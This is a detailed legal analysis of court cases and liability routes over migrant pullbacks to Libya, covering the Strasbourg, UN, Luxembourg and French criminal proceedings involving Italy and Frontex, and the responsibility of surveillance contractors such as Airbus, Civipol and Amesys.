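The Sea-Watch 3 brought 59 people to Italy, at least 20 died and the Libyans took 47 back, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Seminal case on 'pullback' policy submitted by Professor Violeta Moreno-Lax*. Seventeen people, including the parents of two children who had drowned, applied to the Strasbourg court in 2018 in *S.S. and Others v. Italy*. Fifteen of them had reached Italy, six by escaping from the *Ras Jadir*. Its crew took the other two to Libya, where they say they suffered beatings, starvation, sexual abuse and torture before returning to Nigeria.

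The applicants said that Italy had exposed them to death and ill-treatment by leaving the rescue to a Libyan crew. They relied on the right to life and the bans on torture, slavery and collective expulsion. Italy owed them these rights only if they were within its jurisdiction. In *Disneyland Strasbourg*, Spijkerboer (2025) separates two arguments that they were. The first rests on Italy's general policy of paying, training and equipping the Libyan coast guard, which would foreseeably lead to deaths and abuse. The second is that Rome could have kept control of the rescue that morning and put the Sea-Watch 3 in charge.

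The applicants had a good deal of evidence for the first argument. Allinson notes in *ECtHR clears Italy of responsibility in 2017 Libya pullbacks and deaths* that an Italian vessel had been acting as Libya's coordination centre, and that a court in Catania had described Libyan operations as taking place "under the aegis of the Italian navy".

On 12 June 2025 the Strasbourg court unanimously declared the application inadmissible, so it never decided whether anyone had violated the applicants' rights. It held that Italy had not controlled that part of the sea. It also found that Italy had not controlled the applicants, because the *Ras Jadir*'s crew acted independently and ignored the Italian helicopter's requests, and that Italy's money, boats and training did not give it decisive influence over the Libyan coast guard. Allinson reads the decision as limiting control to physical control, which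 an applicant must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

The remaining question was whether the phone call had created jurisdiction. In an earlier case about Cyprus and Turkey, the court had accepted that a state can create a jurisdictional link with people abroad by opening criminal proceedings about what happened to them. It refused to treat a rescue procedure the same way, reasoning that if answering a distress call created jurisdiction, states would have a reason not to answer.

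This concern is reasonable, since a rule that penalised the first rescue centre to answer a distress call could lead to deaths. Spijkerboer replies that Italy has already gone to great lengths since *Hirsi* to avoid rescuing people itself, and that the decision encourages it to continue. Drury, in *S.S. and Others v. Italy*, objects that the judges considered only two possibilities: that a phone call in Rome brings everyone crossing the central Mediterranean under Italian jurisdiction, or that it changes nothing. They could have asked how much the people in this dinghy depended on what the Italian authorities did next.

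Allinson makes a more technical objection. Under the convention, the test is whether a state controlled the applicants, but the court also asked whether Italy controlled the Libyan crew, which is closer to the test for attributing the crew's conduct to Italy. She has a point, although the two questions are hard to separate on these facts. Once the *Ras Jadir* had arrived, Italy could affect what happened to the people in the water only through its crew, who did not listen. Italy had much more power over the outcome before the ship arrived, and the decision is least convincing on that period.

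In general remarks that did not affect the result, the judges wrote that migration agreements with third countries put extremely vulnerable people at serious risk, and that the sea cannot be an area outside the law. They also conceded that the outcome might seem unsatisfactory to the applicants. The European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy* (2025) points to other rules on rescue at sea, refugees and state responsibility that governed the events. But the court cannot enforce those rules, and the applicants have no obvious court that can.

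*S.S.* does not settle what would happen if a European rescue centre gave a direct order. Biondi thinks the applicants' argument was sound but did not fit the facts of their case, and describes an incident from 10 May 2017 that would have supported it better. The Sea-Watch 3 was first to arrive and better equipped, but Rome allegedly told the Libyan coast guard to take command at the scene and the Sea-Watch 3 to stand by. The Libyan ship *Ras Jadir* then took the people back to Libya. If so, Rome chose the Libyan ship over a safer one, whereas in the November incident in *S.S.* it called on every ship in the area.

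Libya had declared the rescue region only four months before the shipwreck. The court could not establish whether the declaration had taken effect, but said that this was not decisive.

### The UN committee's broader test

Four years before the *S.S.* decision, the UN Human Rights Committee answered a very similar question differently in *A.S. and Others v. Italy* (2021). The committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that Italy, Malta and Libya have all joined. Relatives of people who died when a boat sank in Malta's rescue region in October 2013 brought the case. The passengers had called Rome, which later told the Maltese authorities, though exactly when was in dispute.

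Italy argued that the boat had sunk outside both its territory and its rescue region. The committee nevertheless found that the passengers were under both Italian and Maltese jurisdiction. For a while Rome had been the only authority that knew of the emergency and so the only one that could respond. Italy also had a navy ship close by, and the Rome centre had stayed involved throughout. The committee found that these facts created a "special relationship of dependency", and that Italy's decisions had directly affected the passengers in a way that was "reasonably foreseeable" in light of its legal duties.

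Australia had sent asylum seekers, including unaccompanied minors, to a detention centre on the Pacific island state of Nauru. In January 2025 the committee held Australia responsible under the covenant for their arbitrary detention there. Australia had arranged and paid for the centre and hired the contractors who ran it, so it had far more control there than any European state is known to have over a Libyan centre. It had also held the people itself before sending them away. The decisions support the argument that a state remains responsible after a transfer, but they add little to a case in which Europe never had the person in its custody.

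The reasoning in *A.S.* fits a surveillance flight better. At 05:20 GMT on 30 July 2021, Frontex may have been the only European body that knew where the wooden boat was, and what happened next depended heavily on whom it told. A lawyer could describe that as dependency. But the situation differs from *A.S.* in that the passengers had not called Frontex and the EU has not joined the covenant. A complaint would therefore have to target Italy or Malta, and its success would depend on what their rescue centres knew and did.

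The committee's findings also carry less weight than a Strasbourg judgment, and it cannot make a government pay. After losing, the *S.S.* applicants could not have complained to it about Italy because, according to Spijkerboer, the two procedures exclude each other. He suggests that people in a similar position go to the committee instead and complain about Italy and Libya together. The UN committee could at least examine both countries' roles in a pullback, which Strasbourg cannot do because Libya is not a party to its convention. *Judging a Ghost*, on Völkerrechtsblog, argues that Libya's absence was the real reason for the *S.S.* decision.

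### WS and Others v. Frontex

A Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children brought the first of the two Luxembourg cases. They arrived on the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016 and said they wanted to apply for asylum. A few days later Greece and Frontex flew them to Türkiye in a joint return operation, in which a member state removes people and Frontex coordinates. The family feared that Türkiye would send them back to Syria, so they fled to Iraq. They complained to Frontex, which rejected their complaints, and they sued it in 2021.

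Their claim was for non-contractual liability, the duty of an EU body to pay for damage it causes outside any contract. A claimant must prove that the body committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals, that the damage is real and certain, and that the breach directly caused the damage.

The General Court considered only the third condition, causation, and dismissed the claim in September 2023. It reasoned that Frontex could not have caused the family's losses because only member states can decide on asylum and returns, while Frontex provides only technical support. It also found that the family's expenses in Türkiye and Iraq resulted from their own choices.

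On 18 December 2025, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union set most of that judgment aside in *WS and Others v Frontex* (2025). It reasoned that EU law allows joint return operations only for people who have a written, enforceable return decision, so Frontex must check that everyone on the flight has one. This does not interfere with the member states' powers, because Frontex would be checking that a decision exists, not whether it is right. Frontex confirmed at the hearing that Greece had not sent it a list of people with return decisions. Greece had instead sent a list of people who had not applied for asylum.

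The Grand Chamber also rejected the General Court's finding that only Greece could be liable for what happened on the plane. Greece is liable for the acts of the teams working under its instructions, but Frontex can also be liable because it has its own duties to monitor respect for fundamental rights. Frontex can avoid liability only by showing that the alleged irregularities are unrelated to any fault of its staff, or that its failures had no link to the damage.

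The ruling on causation is more complicated, and matters more for Libya. The damage must follow "sufficiently directly" from the unlawful conduct, which must be its determining cause. Showing that the damage would not have happened without that conduct is not enough. A decision by the victim can break the causal link if the victim was free to decide otherwise.

Up to this point, the General Court had taken the same approach, but it wrongly judged a refugee family as if they were a company. Judges can expect an experienced trader to calculate risks rationally, but not parents who have fled a war and fear that the next country will send their children back to it. If the family's decision to leave Türkiye was a reasonable response to their situation, even if not the only possible one, it does not break the causal link. The Grand Chamber considered this especially important where people have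 been taken to a country where they face a concrete risk of refoulement.

Similarly, the court held that although complaints to Frontex do not require a lawyer, this does not automatically rule out compensation for the cost of the lawyers who had helped with them. This may be the judgment's most practical point, as few people in the family's position could write a complaint in an EU language without help.

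The family did not win everything. They cannot recover the cost of travelling to Greece, and several documents they filed late remain excluded, including one they had forgotten to attach. They also failed to get a ruling on joint and several liability, under which each wrongdoer can be made to pay the whole damage and must then recover the others' shares. The Court of Justice would not consider this argument because the family first raised it on appeal. Before the General Court, they had argued only that Frontex was liable alongside Greece, each for its own staff. The Court of Justice's advocate general, Tamara Ćapeta, had supported parallel liability in her advisory opinion before the judgment.

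The judges therefore neither accepted nor rejected joint and several liability, though they noted that it departs from the general principles of EU liability. Carlier and Frasca (2026), in *Time to ring the Bell*, expect separate findings, with Frontex and Greece each answering for its own share. A family might then have to sue Frontex in Luxembourg and Greece elsewhere over the same flight. The judgment also did not decide whether Greece had issued return decisions for this family, and it awarded them no money. The press release *Joint return operations* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) confirms that the General Court must judge the claim again.

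### Hamoudi v. Frontex

The second case is about proof. Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos on 28 April 2020 with 21 other people, intending to apply for asylum. By his account, the local police took their phones, drove them to the beach and forced them back to sea. The Turkish coast guard picked them up the next day. He also says a Frontex surveillance plane flew over them several times, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025).

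He sued in 2022. His evidence was his own statement, an article by the investigative website Bellingcat, and four screenshots from videos in the article. He asked the General Court to hear him as a witness and to order Frontex to hand over documents, including its operational plan and its incident reports for those two days.

In December 2023 the General Court dismissed the claim as manifestly unfounded because the claimant had not proved conclusively that he had been there. He was hard to recognise in the blurry screenshots, he remembered only that he had travelled in April, and he had not identified anyone else in the group. The judges added that a claimant's own testimony generally has little value as evidence.

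The Court of Justice overturned this on the same day it decided *WS*. In *Hamoudi v Frontex* (2025), it held that victims of a pushback need only present prima facie evidence that the operation took place, that Frontex participated in it and that they were there. Prima facie evidence is enough to support a claim unless something rebuts it. A detailed, specific and consistent account can meet this standard. Hamoudi had met it with his statement and the article, and forgetting the exact date did not count against him.

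The court gave several reasons. The police do not identify people during a pushback, and they may take the phones people could have used to record it. Frontex monitors the borders, collects operational data and must watch over fundamental rights. It is therefore likely to have relevant information, especially where it is running an operation, as it was in the Aegean at the time. For a victim, a claim for damages may be the only effective remedy against Frontex in the EU courts. If judges insisted on conclusive proof, Frontex would have "de facto immunity".

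Once there is prima facie evidence, the General Court must investigate. In Hamoudi's case it had to obtain all the relevant information from Frontex, and it should not have refused to hear him. If nothing it finds rebuts his account, it must treat the account as proved. Frontex had argued that it knew nothing of the incident, but the Court of Justice did not accept this without further explanation. It noted that a report by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, mentioned expulsions on the same dates, and that two of Frontex's own units had found the Bellingcat article credible.

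This is a large change, but the lighter standard applies only to the pushback and Hamoudi's presence at it. He still has to prove that Frontex breached its duties, for example by not suspending its operation in Greece, and that this breach caused his suffering. A court could accept his whole account and still find that the harm would have occurred even if Frontex had pulled out.

Both cases have been back at the General Court since December 2025. On 6 November 2026, *The 2026 Recast Proposal for Frontex Regulation* (Salzano, 2026) still described them as pending. The WS family's flight was ten years ago.

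### Would this help the passengers of the wooden boat?

A passenger on the wooden boat could sue Frontex in Luxembourg and ask for the same easier standard of proof as Hamoudi. The reasons for that standard only partly apply to a pullback.

| Reason for easing the burden of proof | Samos, April 2020 | Wooden boat, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims can hardly collect evidence | Police took their phones, by Hamoudi's account | A Libyan crew took them to a country where detention was almost certain |
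| Frontex is likely to have records | Two Frontex operations were under way in the area | The drone's track, entries in the incident database and 36 documents of communications |
| A damages claim may be the only effective remedy against Frontex | Yes | Yes |
| The authorities expelled people from EU territory | Yes, by Hamoudi's account | No, the crew seized them in international waters |
| Frontex participated in the operation | Alleged: its operations and a plane overhead | Disputed: at most, it detected the boat and sent an alert |

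The first three reasons apply at least as strongly to the wooden boat. The fourth does not, but this seems to matter little. The court mentioned EU territory when describing what had happened to Hamoudi, and gathering evidence is no easier in a Libyan detention centre than on a raft in the Aegean. The main difficulty is showing that Frontex "participated". Frontex would say that it was not part of any operation with the *Ras Jadir* and had only alerted the authorities. Claimants would answer that the interception began with the alert.

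The easier standard would also matter less for the wooden boat, because Sea-Watch filmed the interception and it is not in doubt. The missing evidence is any message that Frontex in Warsaw may have sent to Tripoli. The most useful part of *Hamoudi* for these passengers is therefore the judges' duty to obtain Frontex's files.

Victims suing for damages may have a better chance of getting Frontex's documents than Sea-Watch did. Before the hearing in Sea-Watch's case, Amnesty International's *Frontex’s lack of transparency on Libyan cooperation to be heard in court* (2023) warned that Frontex's human rights pledges would be "tokenistic" without transparency. Human Rights Watch reports that the General Court nevertheless let Frontex rely on a blanket claim of public security without explaining it in detail. Sea-Watch was using the public's right of access to documents, under which anything released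 to one person is released to everybody. In a damages case, judges can order a party to produce evidence without publishing it, so the security argument that defeated Sea-Watch might not defeat a victim's request.

A pullback claim would be easier than Hamoudi's or the WS family's in one respect. Frontex's regulation makes it "fully responsible" for any activity for which it is solely responsible. In Greece it was supporting a member state that gave the orders, but over the central Mediterranean it charters the aircraft itself and its own staff in Warsaw decide whom to alert, so it can't attribute the decision to a member state.

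The duty Frontex breached is less clear. The regulation requires it to ensure that nobody is "handed over or returned" to the authorities of a country where they face a serious risk of torture. To apply this ban, or the similar one in the 2014 regulation on sea surveillance, a judge would have to accept that passing on a boat's position can count as handing people over. Frontex would also rely on its duty to alert coastal authorities. *WS* is encouraging for claimants because the court rejected Frontex's description of its work as purely technical and derived a concrete duty to check from a general duty to respect rights. Requiring Frontex to check whether a safer ship is near would be a small step from requiring it to check that a return decision exists.

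Causation is the most serious obstacle. The alert has to be the determining cause of the detention or abuse, not just a necessary condition for it. In *WS* the decisions at issue were the victims' own, whereas a pullback involves decisions by a Libyan crew and later by Libyan guards. The court accepted that Greek and EU failures can both have contributed to the same harm, which suggests that another body's involvement does not always break the causal link. But Greek officers and Frontex staff were working on the same operation under a common plan, and no one has shown that the Libyan coast guard takes instructions from Frontex.

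Compensation from the EU requires a determining cause, which is a stricter test than the significant contribution required for complicity under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles. A Frontex alert could therefore make the EU complicit in an arbitrary detention without giving the detainee a successful claim for damages. As under the complicity rule, a claim for detention would have a better chance than one for torture. A detention claim would also be stronger for a boat intercepted in 2026 than for one intercepted in 2021, because notifying Tripoli is now more likely to lead to an interception.

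The Luxembourg judgments probably allow claimants in a pullback case to get past the first stage and see Frontex's files. The claimants would probably still lose unless those files show that Frontex did more than send a boat's position to a rescue centre.

### An attempt to stop the flights

Another case does not depend on what caused one person's injuries. In May 2024 the legal organisation front-LEX and a Sudanese member of the group Refugees in Libya asked Frontex's director, Hans Leijtens, to stop the cooperation. They objected that Frontex also passes on the coordinates of boats that are not in distress, according to *Frontex should no longer hand over refugees* (2024). In October they went to the General Court, where the case was pending according to Refugees in Libya's page *FM v Frontex*.

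*FM v Frontex* is an action for failure to act, in which judges can find that an EU body unlawfully failed to take a decision. The applicant relies on the article of the Frontex regulation that requires the director to suspend or end an activity linked to serious or persistent violations of fundamental rights. The case is the most direct challenge so far to Frontex passing boats' positions to Libya. If it succeeds, it would affect everyone who crosses, not only the people on one boat.

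This case also has weaknesses. The director has to act only if he "considers" that there are such violations, which leaves him some discretion. The applicant must also show a right to demand this particular decision, and EU courts are usually strict about that. Unlike the damages cases, it would not lead to compensation for anybody.

### Pushbacks lose some protection too

Carlier and Frasca see a growing gap between pushback cases, where the Luxembourg court is strict, and pullback cases, which the Strasbourg court is unwilling to examine. They propose that Strasbourg borrow from *Hamoudi*. Where a state has signed an agreement with a third country and paid its forces, prima facie evidence would create a presumption that the state is linked to what those forces do, and the state would have to rebut it. This would shift the argument to documents that governments hold. It would also require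 the Strasbourg court to give up much of what it said in *S.S.* about physical control.

The court seems to be moving the other way. On 24 November 2026 it ruled on Poland's and Latvia's pushbacks of people to Belarus, which European governments accuse of "instrumentalising" migrants by sending them to the border to put pressure on the EU. The court found violations by both countries, according to the Euronews headline *Poland, Latvia violated human rights by removing migrants to Belarus* (2026). But Amnesty International objects to the reasoning in *Judgments on ‘instrumentalization’ of migration a devastating blow* (2026). It says the court found that, in instrumentalisation cases, summary returns breach the ban on torture only if applicants show "evident personal vulnerabilities" or can demonstrate a real and immediate threat to life or risk of ill-treatment.

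If Amnesty's reading is right, people whom border guards push back from European soil may now have to prove something about their individual circumstances. *Hirsi* did not require this of the people on the Italian ships, because it was enough that Italy knew or should have known how Libya treated irregular migrants in general. The new cases concern a land border and a hostile neighbour, so governments cannot simply apply the result to the Mediterranean, though some will probably try.

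### Criminal courts

A criminal court examines what one person did and knew, so it does not have to decide whether a state had jurisdiction over the victim in the convention's sense. One such case in Italy has ended in a conviction, though again of someone who had the migrants on board. In July 2018 the captain of the *Asso 28*, an Italian supply ship serving an offshore oil platform, picked up 101 people and delivered them to Tripoli. A court in Naples sentenced him to a year in prison for abandoning vulnerable people and landing them unlawfully. Italy's highest court upheld the conviction in 2024, reasoning that Libya is not a safe place. The ruling is a warning to captains, but it does not easily extend to an officer on land who tells a Libyan crew where to go.

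The International Criminal Court (ICC) has pursued abuses in Libyan detention. In January 2025 it issued a warrant for Osama Elmasry Njeem, known as Almasri, over alleged crimes against detainees, including migrants, at Mitiga prison in Tripoli. Italian police arrested him in Turin the next day. An appeal court in Rome released him two days later on procedural grounds, and the Italian government flew him home on a state aircraft. That October, ICC judges found that Italy had failed to cooperate, and Italy's Chamber of Deputies refused to let prosecutors pursue two ministers and a senior government official over the release.

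Germany was more cooperative. In July 2025 its police arrested Khaled El Hishri, whom the court suspects of committing crimes as a senior official at the same prison, and in December 2025 Germany handed him over to the court. Neither case accuses a European, but both could help later claimants, because a judgment on conditions at Mitiga would establish the wrongful act that is required for any finding of European complicity.

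The most advanced proceedings against a European official are in France and concern Fabrice Leggeri, who ran Frontex from 2015 until he resigned in 2022. In April 2024 two French groups, the Human Rights League and Utopia 56, accused him of complicity in crimes against humanity. According to TRIAL International's *Fabrice Leggeri*, he is accused of encouraging his staff to help Libyan and Greek authorities intercept migrants' boats. Leggeri, who now sits in the European Parliament for the far-right National Rally, denies the accusations.

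In March 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found grounds for a judicial investigation into former Frontex chief Leggeri for alleged crimes against humanity, according to Reuters' *France to investigate ex-EU border chief for alleged crimes against humanity* (2026). ANSA's *Former Frontex chief Leggeri is under investigation for "crimes against humanity"* dates the formal opening to May and adds torture to the alleged crimes. Salzano reports that the investigation was still open in November. The threshold for opening an investigation is low, so this one is little indication of whether Leggeri will stand trial.

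French law is fairly favourable to the complainants on what an accomplice must know or intend. In 2021, in a case about the cement company Lafarge in Syria, France's highest court held that anyone who knows that others are committing or about to commit crimes against humanity, and helps them, can be an accomplice without sharing their aims. The unresolved question of intent under Article 16 may therefore matter less in a Paris court than in a dispute between states.

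The complainants would still have to connect Leggeri personally with the help. A director sets priorities and approves operations, while duty staff in Warsaw send the alerts. An instruction to favour Libyan interceptions would be strong evidence, but a general policy of notifying all the responsible rescue centres would be much weaker. The judge can question former staff. Documents will be harder to get, because EU law makes the Union's archives inviolable, and a French judge cannot simply have the police search Frontex's headquarters.

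## Since 2020: what private contractors answer for

The rule that keeps French police out of Frontex's headquarters does not cover contractors' offices. National courts can hear claims against the private firms that fly surveillance aircraft or supply partner governments with databases and phone tools, and can order them to hand over records. But no court is known to have ruled against a company over the treatment of someone Libyan forces took back. One reason is that the firms do only part of the work, and their share varies considerably.

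### The Heron drone

In October 2020 Frontex hired Airbus DS Airborne Solutions (ADAS), an Airbus subsidiary in Bremen, and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which the Israeli state owns, to operate IAI's Heron drone over the Mediterranean. According to Airbus (2020), the service includes the aircraft, its sensors, the communication links, storage for mission data and "all necessary experts managing the system". The framework contract, worth 50 million euros, fixes the terms in advance so that Frontex can order flights as it needs them.

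Frontex therefore buys flights rather than owning the drone. ADAS staff control it from take-off to landing and transmit the images to Warsaw, where Frontex's own staff take over. This division may be less strict in practice. In September 2026, the pilot of the Italian drone Falcon01 confirmed having passed a boat's position to the Libyan coast guard, but it was unclear who employed the pilot and whether Warsaw had ordered the message.

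Airbus (2024) announced in December 2024 that it had signed a four-year follow-on contract, starting in early 2025. According to Airbus (2026), the Heron in Malta had flown 10,000 hours by March 2026, or about five and a half hours a day over five years. ADAS now also flies from Crete.

Frontex put half a billion euros into aerial surveillance of the Mediterranean between 2017 and 2024, according to the Italian magazine Altreconomia, and the first Heron contract equals about a tenth of that. Spending on border drones is still growing, and the EU added 130 million euros in October 2026, according to Euronews' *EU adds €130 million to drone funding in border security push* (2026).

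### Civipol's identity projects

Civipol, a consultancy, ran much of the trust fund's identity work in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. The French state owns 40 per cent of the company, and Thales, Airbus DS and Safran are among the other shareholders, according to Biometric Update's *EU border control aid and connections to biometrics contractors alarm Privacy International*. Airbus therefore has an interest in both supply chains.

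In Senegal, Civipol assessed the existing system and drew up the management plan, and was then to carry out the project with Enabel, Belgium's development agency. In Côte d'Ivoire it provided technical assistance. A firm that assesses a government's needs and then helps to meet them has some reason to find large needs. Thales, a Civipol shareholder, sells biometric identity systems, which adds to the concern. Auditors therefore have good reason to check who won the equipment contracts, but this does not show that any shareholder gained from Civipol's advice.

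Privacy International found that the Senegalese project included a data protection study but apparently no assessment of its effect on privacy or human rights. The Commission paid for the project, and the Senegalese government was to own and use the database. Civipol's work would therefore have ended before any officer searched the database for a fingerprint, whereas ADAS staff take part in every flight.

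### When a contractor acts for the EU or a state

Hiring a company does not remove the EU's responsibility under international law. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles attribute the conduct of agents to the organisation they act for, and an agent can be any person or entity the organisation charges with carrying out, or helping to carry out, one of its functions. ADAS fits this description when it flies a search pattern for Frontex. If an ADAS pilot radioed Tripoli against instructions, that would probably also be the EU's act, because the articles cover agents who exceed their authority while acting in an official capacity.

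Civipol may be an EU agent too, since the Commission engaged it to carry out development projects. If so, the Commission's reply to the auditors that implementing partners were responsible for protecting human rights would not settle who is responsible under international law. France is less likely to be responsible for Civipol's conduct. The tests that apply to Libya's militias (public powers conferred by law, or a state's instructions, direction or control) also apply to companies, and under the International Law Commission's commentary, owning a company is not enough by itself. A claimant would have to show that the French interior ministry had used its influence over Civipol to obtain a particular result in Dakar.

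EU law is narrower. Frontex must pay for damage that its "departments" or "staff" cause, and ADAS pilots are neither. A passenger suing in Luxembourg would have a stronger case relying on the alert, which Frontex's own staff normally send, or arguing that Frontex failed to supervise the contractor. Outsourcing the flights therefore protects Frontex much less than leaving the interceptions to Libya does.

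### Suing or prosecuting the company

A company can be liable for its own conduct even if that conduct is also the EU's act. Victims cannot sue it in Strasbourg or Luxembourg, but they can sue it in the country where it has its seat, which for ADAS is Germany. Under EU rules, a German court would normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, which for injuries in a Tripoli prison is Libyan law. The claimants would also have to show what ADAS did wrong. It flew an aircraft with permission and sent the images to an agency that EU law gives the task of border surveillance.

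Prosecutors' other options depend heavily on the country. French law lets them prosecute companies themselves. German criminal law applies only to individuals, although the authorities can impose an administrative fine on a company whose managers commit offences. In cases involving ordinary business services, German courts generally convict a supplier who knew that the customer was set on a crime, but usually not one who merely thought it possible, unless the risk was very high.

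The International Criminal Court cannot try companies. Under its statute, a person is liable as an accomplice only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. French law requires only that the accomplice knew of the crime and helped, as Verfassungsblog's *Setting It in Stone* (2026) explains. A manager who sold surveillance equipment purely for profit might therefore be guilty under French law but not under the ICC statute.

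### Audits and export licences

The contract gives Frontex the most direct power over ADAS. Under the Commission's standard terms for service contracts, which EU agencies commonly adapt, the buyer, the Court of Auditors and the anti-fraud office OLAF can audit the contractor for several years after the last payment. The buyer can also end the contract if the contractor breaks it. Boat passengers have no such rights because they are not parties to the contract. Auditors would mostly check whether the company had delivered the flights at the agreed price, so it could easily pass an audit even if its drones had found every boat for the Libyan coast guard.

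Export controls apply before a sale, so they could prevent harm. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which took effect in its current form in September 2021, covers goods and software with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence for items on a common list, which includes phone interception equipment, internet surveillance systems and some tools for extracting data from phones. They also need one for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" if the authorities tell them the items may be meant for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If a company's own checks show this, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

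Neither supply chain fits these rules well. The Heron flies from EU airports for an EU customer, so its flights are not exports, and a boat's coordinates are not controlled technology. The definition of cyber-surveillance items covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance. Under the Commission's 2024 guidelines, these can include facial recognition used to analyse stored video, but an identity database of openly collected fingerprints would probably not qualify.

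Training is another gap in the regulation. Access Now reports that EU programmes taught Moroccan security officials to copy data from phones with software from Cellebrite and MSAB, another maker of extraction tools. The regulation controls technical assistance mainly where it relates to weapons of mass destruction or to military uses in countries under an arms embargo, so a course for border police could go ahead without a licence even if the software itself needed one.

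A licence is also little evidence of how officials weighed the risk. Governments decide on applications in private, victims have no part in the procedure, and the government granting the licence may want good relations with the buyer.

### Due diligence, defective products and complaints

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chain, and to act on what they find. After a sale, the directive covers only distribution, transport and storage by partners working for the company. Even these are excluded for export-controlled products once the authorities have approved the export. A surveillance company therefore has no duty under the directive to find out what a foreign police force does with its product.

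The EU then scaled back the directive. In 2025 it postponed the first deadlines, and in February 2026 it limited the duties to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above 1.5 billion euros, up from 1,000 employees and 450 million euros. These duties are to apply from July 2029. The 2026 changes also removed a common EU rule on civil liability and the requirement to apply that rule where foreign law would otherwise govern the claim. Removing that requirement may matter more than the thresholds for someone injured in Libya, because it leaves the case under Libyan law.

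Airbus is large enough to be covered by the directive. One of its subsidiaries operates the Heron flights itself, so Airbus's duty to examine them should be clearer than a software seller's duty to examine its customers. But the current Heron contract ends in early 2029, a few months before the duties begin. Civipol is almost certainly too small for the directive, as most specialist surveillance firms are. The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) had asked for the directive to cover small companies, citing Amesys, a French firm that sold surveillance equipment to Libya.

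The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise later from updates under its control.

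The directive would help few migrants. Software that guides a Libyan crew to a boat is working as its maker intended, and the directive compensates for death, injury and damage to property or data, but not for detention itself. Families would have a stronger claim if a detection program missed a sinking boat. They could argue that the program lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and the manufacturer could not reduce its liability by pointing to officers who had also missed the boat. But the families would first have to learn that a program had scanned the images, and nothing published about the Heron drone shows that its images are scanned by one.

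People can also complain under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which since 2023 have explicitly covered the sale and use of technology. Each participating government has a contact point that offers mediation and can publish its conclusions but cannot order compensation. In 2015 the British contact point criticised the spyware company Gamma International for its lack of human rights checks, after Privacy International and others complained that it had supplied Bahrain. The contact point could not establish whether Gamma had done so. A complaint against Airbus would not face that difficulty, because the company announces its work for Frontex in press releases.

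### The case against Amesys

The most advanced case on surveillance sold to Libya is about political opponents, but it shows what a prosecutor has to prove against a supplier. In 2007 Amesys signed a contract with Muammar Gaddafi's government for Eagle, a system that intercepted and analysed communications, according to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026). The Wall Street Journal revealed the firm's role in August 2011, and that October FIDH and France's Human Rights League filed a criminal complaint for complicity in torture.

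The Paris prosecutor opposed an investigation, and it went ahead only after the Court of Appeal sided with the investigating judge in January 2013. French courts could hear the case because the UN torture convention lets them try torture committed abroad by foreigners if the suspect is in France. Amesys met that condition because its registered office was there. Complainants do not always have such a basis for jurisdiction. In February 2025 the same Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a case against clothing companies over forced labour in Xinjiang, in which the prosecutor had argued that French courts lacked jurisdiction.

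Six Libyans joined the proceedings. Five were tortured during the 2011 uprising after the security services identified them through their electronic communications. The sixth was arrested at the end of 2009 and said that his interrogators had asked about messages he had exchanged. FIDH thinks this suggests that the services were using Eagle by then. The judges also obtained files from Gaddafi's security services that show surveillance of opponents by email address. This is unusually good evidence linking a product to particular victims, and it became available largely because the regime had fallen. A person stopped by border police in Senegal or Mauritania after a phone search is unlikely to see the police file.

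In 2021 the judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees. The following year the Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and the executives and cancelled those against the employees. The judges then refused to order an expert analysis of what Eagle could do because they thought it unnecessary, but the Court of Appeal partly overruled them. The expert reported in March 2025, and the judges completed their investigation on 18 September 2025, almost fourteen years after the complaint. When TRIAL International published its review in April 2026, the judges had not yet decided whether to send the case to trial or dismiss it.

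What Amesys knew in 2007 is likely to be a central question. The company says the deal was lawful and made during a diplomatic rapprochement with Libya, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)* (2011). This defence has some merit, because Western governments were courting Gaddafi and the EU did not put internet surveillance systems on its export control list until the end of 2014. But the political contacts can also be used against the company. According to Just Security, meetings in 2005 between associates of Nicolas Sarkozy, later president, and Abdullah Senussi, Gaddafi's intelligence chief, probably eased Amesys's contracts. In 1999 a French court had convicted Senussi in his absence over the bombing of a French airliner. Amesys was selling an interception system to his services, so it had good reason to ask how they treated prisoners.

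The French knowledge test favours the victims here, and French courts do not require that the help was indispensable. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge, the cement company whose case led to the 2021 ruling on complicity, of financing terrorism because it had paid about 5.6 million euros to armed groups in Syria. It was the first conviction of a company for this offence, according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026). The investigation into Lafarge's alleged complicity in crimes against humanity continues, so the verdict does not settle how much a supplier must know about torture.

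The same verdict shows that victims may struggle to get compensation. The court refused to admit 190 former Syrian employees as civil parties because it considered that financing terrorism harms the public interest and not individuals directly. A charge of complicity in torture would avoid this problem, since torture has identifiable victims.

### Nexa and the sale to Egypt

In 2017, FIDH and the Human Rights League filed a second complaint, over Nexa Technologies' 2014 surveillance contract with Egypt. FIDH cites a report in the French magazine Télérama that Amesys had changed its name and shareholders in order to sell to the new Egyptian government. VOA's *Spyware Charges Against French Company Dropped* reports that the Paris Court of Appeal cancelled the charges against Nexa and its managers in December 2022 but let the investigation continue.

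In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nexa Technologies' response* (2024), Nexa says the equipment it sold to Egypt recorded only which internet addresses connected with each other, not the content of messages or precise locations. It adds that the sale went through French export control and "was not denied", and that the Egyptian customer removed the equipment around 2019. Nexa says the court dropped the charges for these reasons. It also denies any part in the Libyan sale and refers questions to Atos, which owns Amesys, now called Advantix.

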